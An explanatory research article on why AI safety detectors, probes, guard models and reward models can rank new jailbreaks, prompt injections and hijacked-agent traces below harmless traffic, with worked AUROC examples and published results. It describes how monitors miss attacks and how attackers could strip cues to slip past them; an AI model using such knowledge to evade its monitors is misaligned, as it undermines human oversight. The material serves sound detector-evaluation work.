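# Safety detectors that score worse than chance on new threats

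## What does it mean for a detector to be worse than chance?

A safety detector, or monitor, scores how likely an input, output or action is to be dangerous. Companies that run large language models use detectors to catch people asking for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Programs that let a model read email and web pages use them to look for instructions that attackers have planted there. Spam filters and antivirus software do the same sort of work and are decades older.

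A detector is worse than chance if, given one attack and one harmless item, it picks out the attack less often than a coin toss would. This can happen when attackers come up with new threats, because engineers usually build detectors from examples of threats they already know. Often the detector just gets less accurate on the new attacks, but sometimes it scores them as safer than ordinary harmless traffic.

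Several kinds of detector can fail like this. A text classifier is a small model that reads text and returns a probability for a label. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested one called ProtectAI-v2, whose only labels are SAFE and INJECTION. A guard model does the same job with a full language model. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard labels prompts and responses "safe" or "unsafe" and identifies the kind of unsafe content. A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes as it reads. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) therefore needed very little extra computation. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a human will prefer, and developers use its score as the target when they train another model (Gao, Schulman and Hilton,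 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). An out-of-distribution detector works without examples of attacks and raises an alarm when inputs stop resembling familiar data. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) presents one for streams of images.

Unlike the other detectors, a reward model gives high scores to good answers, so the corresponding failure is scoring a bad answer above a good one.

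### Scores, thresholds and pairs

To use a detector's scores, an operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks items that score above it or sends them for review. Recall is the share of attacks that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that do. Operators usually score a sample of harmless items and set the threshold so that only a small share of them, say 1% or 5%, score above it.

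A detector's false positive rate depends heavily on the sample of prompts used to measure it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a tidy collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to prompts from real chatbot users. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with a stored bank of benign and malicious examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the language model.

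Recall and the false positive rate both change with the threshold, so researchers also use a measure that doesn't, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, interprets this area as the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless item. It equals the fraction of all possible pairs of one attack and one harmless item in which the attack scores higher, with each tie counted as half a pair.

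Suppose five harmless prompts score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and four attacks score 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt. The attacks at 0.90 and 0.80 each score higher than all five harmless prompts, the attack at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the attack at 0.30 scores higher than three. The attack therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 17 pairs, and the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector catches three of the four attacks (a recall of 75%) and wrongly flags one of the five harmless prompts (a false positive rate of 20%).

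Now suppose the attackers change their technique while the harmless prompts stay the same. The four new attacks score 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02. The first scores higher than three harmless prompts, the second scores higher than one, and the other two score higher than none. The attack therefore has the higher score in four of the twenty possible pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, which gives an AUROC of 0.20. In a pair chosen at random, the detector rates the harmless prompt as more dangerous four times out of five.

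Nine items are far too few to conclude anything from. Four attacks and five harmless prompts can be ranked in 126 different orders, all equally likely if the score is unrelated to the label. In 12 of those orders, the attacks get four wins or fewer, which gives an AUROC of 0.20 or lower. Luck alone would therefore produce a result this low about one time in ten. The word "inversion" is best kept for an AUROC that is reliably below 0.5 for a stated group of attacks against a stated comparison group, measured on enough items to rule out luck.

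AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a threshold set on the original scores would no longer work. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, that detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one at its chosen threshold.

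### Three ways to miss every attack

Raise the threshold in the example to 0.75, so that none of the five harmless prompts sets off the alarm. Three quite different sets of attack scores now give the same recall, which is zero:

| Failure | Attack scores | Pairs won | AUROC | Recall at 0.75 | Recall at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold failure | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
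| Blindness | 0.50, 0.30, 0.18, 0.12 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Inversion | 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 | 4 of 20 | 0.20 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In a threshold failure, the score still ranks attacks above harmless prompts, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Lowering it to 0.45 catches all four attacks and raises one false alarm. A blind detector has an AUROC near 0.5, and its score carries no information about the attack. At the lower threshold it catches one attack in four and flags one harmless prompt in five, roughly what picking prompts at random would do. In the inverted case, lowering the threshold to 0.45 raises one false alarm and still catches no attacks. Lowering it further to 0.13 flags four of the five harmless prompts but only one of the four attacks.

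A recall of zero at one threshold does not prove that a detector is inverted. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to produce what it would normally refuse. One family of jailbreaks, SAA, attaches an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, four detectors that read the internals of the model Llama-3-8B all had a recall of 0.000 on SAA. Their AUROCs were 0.918 for MTK, 0.832 for GradSafe, 0.586 for a linear probe and 0.090 for HiddenDetect. MTK and GradSafe failed because of where their thresholds were set, the probe was close to chance, and only HiddenDetect was inverted. The HiddenDetect result is narrow, because the 500 SAA prompts repeat one underlying request with different suffixes and the researchers used an adapted version of the detector.

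Allowing slightly more false positives can fix a threshold failure. On the older Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a rate of 7.6%.

Biswas found a similar spread with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction inside a document that a model will read. The test used 150 instructions that override the model's task, such as an order to answer in code, hidden in emails and tables, along with 778 clean documents. An ordinary language model, asked whether each text contained an injection, reached an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80% of the attacks, because its threshold came from a different dataset and its scores on this one fell in a narrower range. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had an AUROC of 0.585 and missed 97%. ProtectAI-v2 missed the fewest of the three, 69%, but had the worst AUROC, 0.424, because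 it flagged many texts of both kinds, 31% of the attacks and 40% of the clean documents. Biswas gives no margin of error for the 0.424, so it is a mild inversion at most.

Abbasi and colleagues give the clearest numbers for plain blindness. They study AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. Their detectors check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has hijacked the agent. After training on one benchmark, AgentDrift, every detector scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on another, AgentDojo. One of the designs scored 0.996 when both its training and test data came from AgentDojo. The AgentDojo records therefore did contain information that distinguishes attacks, but training on AgentDrift had not fitted the detector to it.

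An AUROC of 0.5 can be misleading because, as Flach points out, a classifier also gets 0.5 if it gives half of one class the highest scores and the other half the lowest. In the example, if the attacks score 0.90, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.02, two score above every benign input and two score below every one, so the attack has the higher score in exactly ten of the twenty pairs. Pooling different attack families can hide an inversion in the same way. HiddenDetect's AUROC on Llama-3 averaged 0.591 over twelve jailbreak families, including 0.090 on SAA.

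### Why a reversed score is worse than a useless one

A single missed attack does the same harm whichever failure let it through. Inversion is worse because of how people and software use a low score.

Kramár and colleagues describe a two-stage system for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that takes little compute scores every prompt. If the score is low enough, the system clears the prompt with no further check, and only prompts in the uncertain middle range go to a large language model. The pair got better results than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic. In one version, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger one.

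But the saving comes from trusting low scores. Suppose the first stage scores some new attack just as it scores harmless text, and forwards 10% of traffic. About 10% of the attacks reach the stronger check, as they would in a random spot check. If the first stage is strongly inverted, far fewer reach it, perhaps none, because the attacks are mostly in the low-scoring traffic that nobody checks again. A human reviewer who works down a queue from the highest score has the same problem. In the inverted example, the top two prompts of the nine are both harmless, while two prompts drawn at random would include at least one attack 72% of the time.

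However, a detector can give an attack a very low score without being inverted. Biswas found that the average attack probability for missed attacks was at most about 0.01 for every detector and dataset with enough misses to measure. This includes the language model with the AUROC of 0.909, which mostly scored harmless documents even lower. AUROC only compares scores with each other, so a high AUROC doesn't mean an operator should read a score of 0.01 as "safe".

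Unlike a blind score, a reliably inverted one still carries information about the attack. It must be responding to some real difference between attacks and harmless items, but in the wrong direction. This could happen if a cue that marked dangerous items in the training data is more common in harmless items than in the new attacks. Reversing the order of the scores in the example turns four wins into sixteen, for an AUROC of 0.80. The reversal turns any AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so HiddenDetect's 0.090 on SAA would become 0.910. Using the reversal requires first knowing which attacks are inverted, because it would ruin the detector on attacks it ranks correctly.

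### Which two groups?

AUROC compares two groups, so changing either group changes what it measures. The earlier detector with an AUROC of 0.85 gave the attacks scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Suppose the target model refuses the two highest-scoring attacks and complies with the two lowest. The successful attacks score lower than the failed ones in all four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0. They score higher than the harmless prompts in seven of ten pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. The same scores can therefore produce an AUROC of 0.85, 0.70 or 0, depending on which groups are compared.

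Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found this pattern in a real model. They wrapped 100 harmful and 100 benign requests in jailbreak templates and scored them with a measure of harmful intent read from the attention patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. The score separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.803. When they ran the 100 harmful prompts on the model, 27 produced a harmful answer and 73 did not. The AUROC for separating the successful prompts from the failed ones was 0.220, with a 95% interval from 0.109 to 0.343. The score is therefore decent at detecting harmful requests, but it tends to rank the ones that work below the ones that fail. Calling it "worse than chance" without saying at which task would misdescribe its performance on the task its designers trained it for, which was detecting harmful requests.

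*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) likewise distinguishes two AUROCs for the same score. The first compares harmful prompts with benign ones. The second compares prompts the model refused with prompts it answered, using only harmful prompts or only benign ones, so a value above 0.5 on this second AUROC means only that the score follows the model's refusals.

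The labels need checking as well, because a faulty label can make a detector look inverted. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.231 for its detector on a prompt-injection benchmark. The benchmark's label measured how accurately the model had carried out the injected task. With the label corrected, the detector's AUROC was 0.975.

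## How can an accurate detector come to point the wrong way?

A detector learns to rely on whatever features separate the dangerous examples from the harmless ones in its training data, and some of those features may have nothing to do with danger. Researchers call these shortcut or spurious cues. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The classifier does well on similar photographs by relying on the landscape, but fails on cows at the beach. It would do even worse on photographs of cows in deserts and camels in pastures, where the landscape points to the wrong animal.

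### The arithmetic of a reversed cue

The simplest kind of detector multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that each cue follows a bell curve among attacks and among harmless items, and that the two classes differ only in their averages. Let *w* be the list of weights, and let *D* list each cue's average among attacks minus its average among harmless items. The covariance matrix *S* records how much each cue varies within a class and how much the cues vary together.

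Now take one attack and one harmless item at random and subtract the harmless score from the attack score. The difference also follows a bell curve. Its average is *w·D*, which is each weight times its gap, added up. Its variance is 2*w*ᵀ*Sw*, because each of the two items contributes *w*ᵀ*Sw*. The attack gets the higher score whenever the difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ( *w·D* / √(2*w*ᵀ*Sw*) )

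where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ(0) = 0.5. The square root is always positive. More noise in the cues can therefore drag the AUROC towards 0.5, but it can't carry it across. Only the sign of *w·D* decides which side of chance the detector falls on, and the two halves of that product come from different places: training fixes *w*, while the threats and traffic that the detector later meets fix *D*.

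Suppose a detector uses two cues that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. In the training data, the first cue, a real sign of danger, has a gap of 1, and the second, a shortcut, has a gap of 2. For independent cues with equal variance, the best weights are proportional to the gaps, so training gives the real cue a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 2. Then *w·D* is 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, *w*ᵀ*Sw* is 1² + 2² = 5, and the AUROC is Φ(5/√10), or 0.94. A detector that used only the real cue would get Φ(1/√2), or 0.76.

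The table keeps the weights and the real cue as they were and changes only the shortcut.

| Shortcut gap in the new data | *w·D* | AUROC with both cues | AUROC with the real cue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 5 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0 (shortcut absent) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| −2 (shortcut reversed) | −3 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

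With a shortcut gap of *g*, *w·D* is 1 + 2*g*, so inversion begins once the gap falls below −0.5. That is only a quarter of the size of the training gap, in the opposite direction. The stronger the shortcut is in training, the smaller the reversal needed. If its training gap had been 4, its weight would also have been 4, and inversion would have begun below −0.25. If the new attacks also lack the real cue, any negative gap causes inversion.

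No test on data from the original source would reveal this. On such data, the detector with the shortcut scores 0.94 and the one without it scores 0.76, so a developer choosing between them would pick the one that later inverts. The detector with the shortcut scores higher only while the shortcut gap stays above about 0.6.

A cue can become more common in harmless prompts than in attacks even if the attacks stay the same. Suppose the attacks in a training set are full of security jargon and the harmless prompts are small talk. If a security company then installs the detector, its engineers' harmless prompts may contain more jargon than the attacks do. Attackers can also deliberately remove a cue from their prompts or add features typical of harmless text.

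When cues are correlated, a detector can invert even though no cue has reversed. If the training gaps are still 1 and 2, but the two cues have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, the best weights are proportional to −1 for the real cue and 2 for the shortcut. The negative weight helps because the cues rise and fall together. A high reading on the real cue is mostly a sign that the shortcut reading is high by chance, and the formula subtracts some of that chance variation. The AUROC on the training data is again 0.94. If the shortcut gap then drops to zero, *w·D* is −1 and the AUROC is 0.30. The new attacks lack the shortcut but still show the real cue as strongly as before, and the negative weight on that cue lowers their scores.

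The formula is only a rough guide to real detectors, because real data rarely follow bell curves and a deep network is not a weighted sum of its inputs. It is still useful for linear probes, which are weighted sums of internal features, and for the many networks that end in such a sum. It explains how a detector can be accurate on familiar threats and worse than chance on new ones, but not how often real shortcuts reverse.

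### A reversed cue in a real network

Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately built such a case, called Colored MNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They swapped the label on a random quarter of the images, so a classifier that relies on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green, with one colour standing for each label. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in a second, but only 10% in the test set. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does during training, but is usually wrong in the test.

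A network trained in the standard way on both training sets together classified 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images correctly (guessing would give 50%). A rule that used only colour would score 85% and 10%, so the network had learned something close to that rule. A network given the same images in greyscale scored 73.5% on the training images and 73.0% on the test images.

These figures are accuracies, but a simplified version of the task allows a conversion to AUROC. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Each bit agrees with the label as often as the corresponding feature does in Colored MNIST. The predictor that best fits the training data follows the colour whenever colour and shape disagree. On the reversed data, it is wrong 90% of the time and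 its scores have an AUROC of 0.145. Ordinary training produces this inversion without any mistake in the procedure.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the remedy that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, exploits a difference between the two training sets. Colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, so predictions based on colour deserve more confidence in one set than in the other. Shape is right 75% of the time in both. IRM lowers the network's error as usual, but adds a penalty whenever scaling the network's output up or down would lower the error on either training set alone. A network that relies on shape can avoid the penalty, but one that relies on colour can't, because a scale that suits one set is wrong for the other. The network trained with IRM scored 70.8% on the training images and 66.9% on the reversed test, not far below the grey-image network.

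Later work has been less encouraging. IRM needed a good deal of tuning even on this toy problem. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which selected a penalty weight of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 steps. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes tests of the original code on another coloured version of the digits, with the training data split in two different ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training in every case, while a network given grey images worked perfectly.

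Kamath and colleagues found that IRM can also do harm. In their example, shape gives the right label 90% of the time, while colour gives it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training sets but only 10% of the time in the test. On this reversed test data, the practical version of IRM had a squared-error loss of 0.38, against 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a predictor that ignores colour. IRM made the confidence of the predictions worse, but it ranks the four possible inputs in the same order as ordinary training does, so both have an AUROC of about 0.83 on the reversed data. Kamath and colleagues also show that IRM is very sensitive to chance differences between samples. They cite a large comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed IRM, in which ordinary training with modern networks and data augmentation did as well as any method designed for changed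 conditions.

Removing colour from the images worked better than every more sophisticated method here because a person already knew that colour was the shortcut. Someone building a detector for threats that don't yet exist usually doesn't know which cues to remove.

### When a better test score means a worse detector

In the two-cue example, adding the shortcut raises the AUROC on familiar data from 0.76 to 0.94 and lowers it on reversed data from 0.76 to 0.17. For some years, real models did not seem to show the same trade-off, which would make the best performers on familiar data the worst on changed data. Several large comparisons of image and language models found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too, and one of the largest, by Wenzel and colleagues in 2022, reported no sign of a trade-off.

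Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that better performance on familiar (in-distribution, or ID) data can come with worse performance on shifted (out-of-distribution, or OOD) data. Their main case is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, used to train tumour detectors. They took ten copies of a network that differed only in the random seed used in their first training, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. They used ten new seeds for each combination of copy and number of passes, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained thousands more with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features from one another.

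Among classifiers built on the same frozen network, longer training tended to raise accuracy on familiar images and lower it on shifted ones. The pattern was clearer among the more varied classifiers, where accuracy on both kinds of image rose together up to a point, after which accuracy on shifted images fell as accuracy on familiar ones kept rising.

Teney and colleagues also found that the trade-off was no longer visible when they kept only the classifiers trained for the full ten passes and plotted all ten frozen networks together. The points fell in a vertical line, with nearly equal accuracy on familiar images and widely different accuracy on shifted ones. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same kind of line. A study that trains every model to its best score on familiar data, or discards the models that fall short of it, leaves out the models that would show the trade-off.

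The inverse pattern also appeared, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets with standard training methods. One was Waterbirds, in which the background, land or water, usually matches the type of bird. Teney and colleagues also generalize the two-cue example by proving that, for a linear model, adding one more spurious feature lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on shifted data, provided the feature's relation to the answer changes enough.

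Finding an inverse relation between models is a weaker result than finding an inverted detector. It means that the better of two models on familiar data is the worse one on shifted data, and both could still be well above chance. In the two-cue example, the detector with the shortcut does worse than the one without it once the shortcut gap drops below about 0.6, but it does not invert until the gap drops below −0.5. Between those values, the detector that scores higher on familiar data is the worse one on shifted data, but neither is inverted. Most of the cases that Teney and colleagues describe could fall in that range.

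They link the pattern to the size of the shift. Small shifts, such as a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way, leave most cues intact, so the two accuracies rise together. Larger shifts make more cues misleading, and under the most extreme shifts almost nothing a model has learned carries over. They call this ordering informal and say it is hard to estimate how common inverse cases are. They doubt that more data alone would help, because a larger sample from a biased source has the same bias.

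### Reward models and style

Reward models provide the best-documented example of a shortcut in a detector that developers use. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first standard test for them. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. This accuracy is similar to an AUROC, except that it only compares answers to the same prompt.

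Scores on RewardBench were high from the start. The leading model, ArmoRM, scored 96.9% on ordinary chat but 76.8% on a harder chat section, which includes good-looking answers to the wrong question. Several other models in the top twenty scored near 50% on that section.

A high score on such a test can come from the wrong cue. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that benchmarks often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* takes both answers from the same model where possible, and plants or selects errors in one of them. It includes three versions of every answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. In the chat section, the concise answers average about 40 tokens (word fragments)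 and the formatted ones more than 400.

Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, in three groups. In the Easy group, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In the Normal group, the two answers have the same style. In the Hard group, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The facts are the same in every group, so switching groups is close to changing the shortcut gap in the two-cue table directly.

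In one example, a correct answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got a reward of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its reward by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66, which is 0.18 higher than the correct answer's.

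The model with the best overall average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy pairs, 74.7% on Normal pairs and 46.6% on Hard pairs. The Hard score became the headline result, as evidence that leading reward models do worse than chance when style opposes correctness. But it comes from one model and shows a mild inversion at most. Among the top twenty models, Hard scores ranged from 33.1% to 69.4%, and several were above 50%.

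The inversion is also much stronger in some subjects than the average shows. On the Hard pairs, the same Skywork model scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. The mathematics section has 529 prompts, far too many for luck to explain a score that low. The combined figure is near 50% largely because the model did so well on safety questions, where the right answer is often a refusal and the wrong one is openly harmful.

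The AUROC formula gives a rough estimate of how much style affects the scores. Applying the inverse of Φ to the Skywork model's three scores gives 1.23 for Easy, 0.67 for Normal and −0.09 for Hard. Correctness alone therefore contributes about 0.67. A style that agrees with correctness adds 0.56, and one that opposes it subtracts 0.75, which is slightly more than correctness contributes. These numbers are only indicative because the calculation treats four quite different subjects as one.

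The shortcut comes from the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets. Length only slightly predicts the label in these datasets, but reward models trained on such data learn a strong link between length and reward. The label also changes between training and test, because the training label records which answer a person chose and the RM-Bench label records which answer is correct. A reward model could therefore predict people's choices quite well, including their preference for long answers, and still be inverted on the Hard pairs.

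### Reward models in 2026

Results published in 2026 show that the average has improved modestly and the worst areas much less. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which led RewardBench in December 2025. It scored 96.6% on their RewardBench test set but 52.4% on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench.

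*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five smaller released models, which averaged 52.5% on the Hard pairs, ranging from 44.6% to 60.0%. All five scored above 76% on safety questions but were strongly inverted on chat questions, scoring between 16.5% and 32.6%.

RM-Bench uses rewritten answers, so its Hard pairs might be unlike anything that occurs naturally. To check, Liu, Miao and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of unaltered answers from a public site where people vote between chatbots. In every pair, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter had chosen the shorter one. On average, the five reward models scored the voter's choice higher in 32.8% of pairs, and the worst model did so in 20.3%. The researchers selected these pairs because the voter had chosen the shorter answer, so the result doesn't measure how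 often voters do that.

Some below-chance scores come from how the test prompt is worded. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, had reward models score short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour as if they were replies to a fixed question. On one set of common-sense moral judgements, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored the acceptable action higher in only 39.4% of pairs. With explicit instructions in the prompt, it did so in 99.6%. The model could therefore tell the two apart, but the original prompt had not instructed it to. This objection applies less to RM-Bench, because its prompts are ordinary questions and requests, each with a correct answer.

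Several teams have tried to remove the style bias, and their results are easiest to read with all three groups of pairs side by side.

| Reward model | Measured by | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Shinoda and colleagues | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX with a length correction | Shinoda and colleagues | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Wang and colleagues | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
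| The same, with reweighted training data | Wang and colleagues | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The length correction estimates how much of each reward is due to length and subtracts it. This raises the Hard score by 30 points but lowers the Easy score by 29. The Normal score, which measures correctness when style neither helps nor hurts, drops slightly. The corrected model is no better at recognising correct answers, but it now does better when the correct answer is the plainer one.

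Wang and colleagues instead reweighted the training data. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's errors on the Easy, Normal and Hard groups, then retrained the model with weights that favoured the Hard group. The Hard score rose by 14 points, the Easy score fell by 14 and the Normal score barely changed, which removed the inversion and left overall accuracy almost the same. A second version with finer targets raised the Hard score by 10 points and the overall score by 1.7, but lowered the Easy score by 6 and the score on the newer version of RewardBench by 4.3.

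Both results fit the two-cue example. Reducing the weight on style raises scores where style misleads and lowers them where style agrees with the truth. Only a stronger real cue would raise all three scores together. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often plain answers are better in actual use, which a benchmark with equal numbers of Easy and Hard pairs doesn't measure. It also depends on whether developers will use the reward model to train another model, which will tend to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

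Shinoda and colleagues wanted to avoid this trade-off. They found the internal units whose activity tracked five stylistic features, including length, bold type and exclamation marks, and fixed those units at their median values. This hardly changed the Easy or Hard scores of the two models they tested. One model's Hard score rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, and the other's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

The edits in *BIASREDUCER* were more effective on the Hard pairs. The method finds directions in a reward model's internal representation that vary with attributes such as length, formatting and confidence, then reduces their influence on the final layer. It chooses which attributes to correct for each new dataset from the answers and their original scores, without using the labels. The average Hard score over the five models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. In the chat section it rose from 26.1% to 44.8%,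 and four of the five models remained below 50%. On the pairs from the voting site, the average rose from 32.8%, well below chance, to 50.8%, about chance.

Correcting a model's preference for a cue can also overshoot, so that the model uses the same cue in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a version of the correct one padded to about 477 words. An older model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, still used length as a shortcut but penalised it. They were more likely to rank a correct solution below the incorrect one when the correct solution was padded.

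## Can a detector invert when nobody is attacking it?

Unlike reward models, which learn from labelled examples, some detectors are built without any examples of what they should catch. Their designers measure a property of each input and assume that, for instance, a low value marks an input to flag. If that assumption is wrong for some kind of input, the detector ranks those inputs as less suspicious than normal ones, even if nobody has tried to fool it. This has happened with detectors of unfamiliar images and of AI-generated images.

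### House numbers that score as familiar

A generative model learns to produce new images like those in its training set. Many such models can also compute an image's likelihood, the probability density the model assigns to it. Training raises the likelihood of the training images. Since the density must add up to one over all possible images, it seems to follow that unfamiliar images will get a low likelihood. An out-of-distribution detector built on this idea raises an alarm when the likelihood is low.

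Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the kind it was trained on. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from a set called SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. The house numbers averaged 2.39, compared with 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.39 for the photographs Glow had trained on. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the gap between the house numbers and the new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged about 3,300 bits per image.

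Two other types of generative model gave the same result, as did other pairs of datasets. Models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and a model trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. Averaging five separately trained models made no difference. But the effect did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

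Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, converted such results into AUROCs, treating unfamiliar images as the attacks and low likelihood as the sign of danger. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.083 on house numbers and 0.001 on handwritten digits, so in almost every pair of a photograph and a digit, the detector rated the photograph as more dangerous. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found an AUROC of 0.064 on house numbers for a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators. When they swapped the training and test datasets, the AUROC was 0.996.

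### How a perfect model can rank images backwards

It's tempting to blame a badly trained model, but the same thing can happen with a perfect one. Suppose that an "image" is a list of 3,072 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that a model has learned this distribution exactly. The log-likelihood of an image *x* is then

log *p*(*x*) = constant − ½‖*x*‖²

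where ‖*x*‖² is the sum of the squares of its 3,072 numbers. The most likely image of all has every number equal to zero, which corresponds to a uniform grey. But the model will practically never generate it. The squares average 1 each, so the sum for a random image is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Nearly all images therefore lie in a thin shell, about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it is so small that it contains almost none of the probability.

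Suppose the detector now sees unfamiliar images whose numbers have a variance of 0.95. The squares of each image's numbers add up to about 2,918 on average, which is 154 below the average for familiar images, with a standard deviation of about 74. If we take one image of each kind, the difference between their sums has a standard deviation of about 108. The unfamiliar image therefore has the larger sum, and hence the lower likelihood, in only about 8% of pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.08. If the unfamiliar images have a variance of 1.05 instead, the AUROC is 0.91, which fits the one-way pattern in the real data. The reversal comes from a tiny difference that adds up over thousands of numbers. With one number per image instead of 3,072, a variance of 0.95 would give an AUROC of 0.49.

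Nalisnick and colleagues found that real images differ in a similar way. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN has lower variance in all three colour channels. For a simplified version of Glow, they estimated the gap in average log-likelihood by multiplying each channel's difference in variance by the square of a number that depends on the model's weights, then adding the results. Squares can't be negative, so no choice of weights would reverse the gap. The estimate is rough and treats the two datasets as having the same mean, but it correctly predicted that moving pixels closer to mid-grey would raise an image's likelihood.

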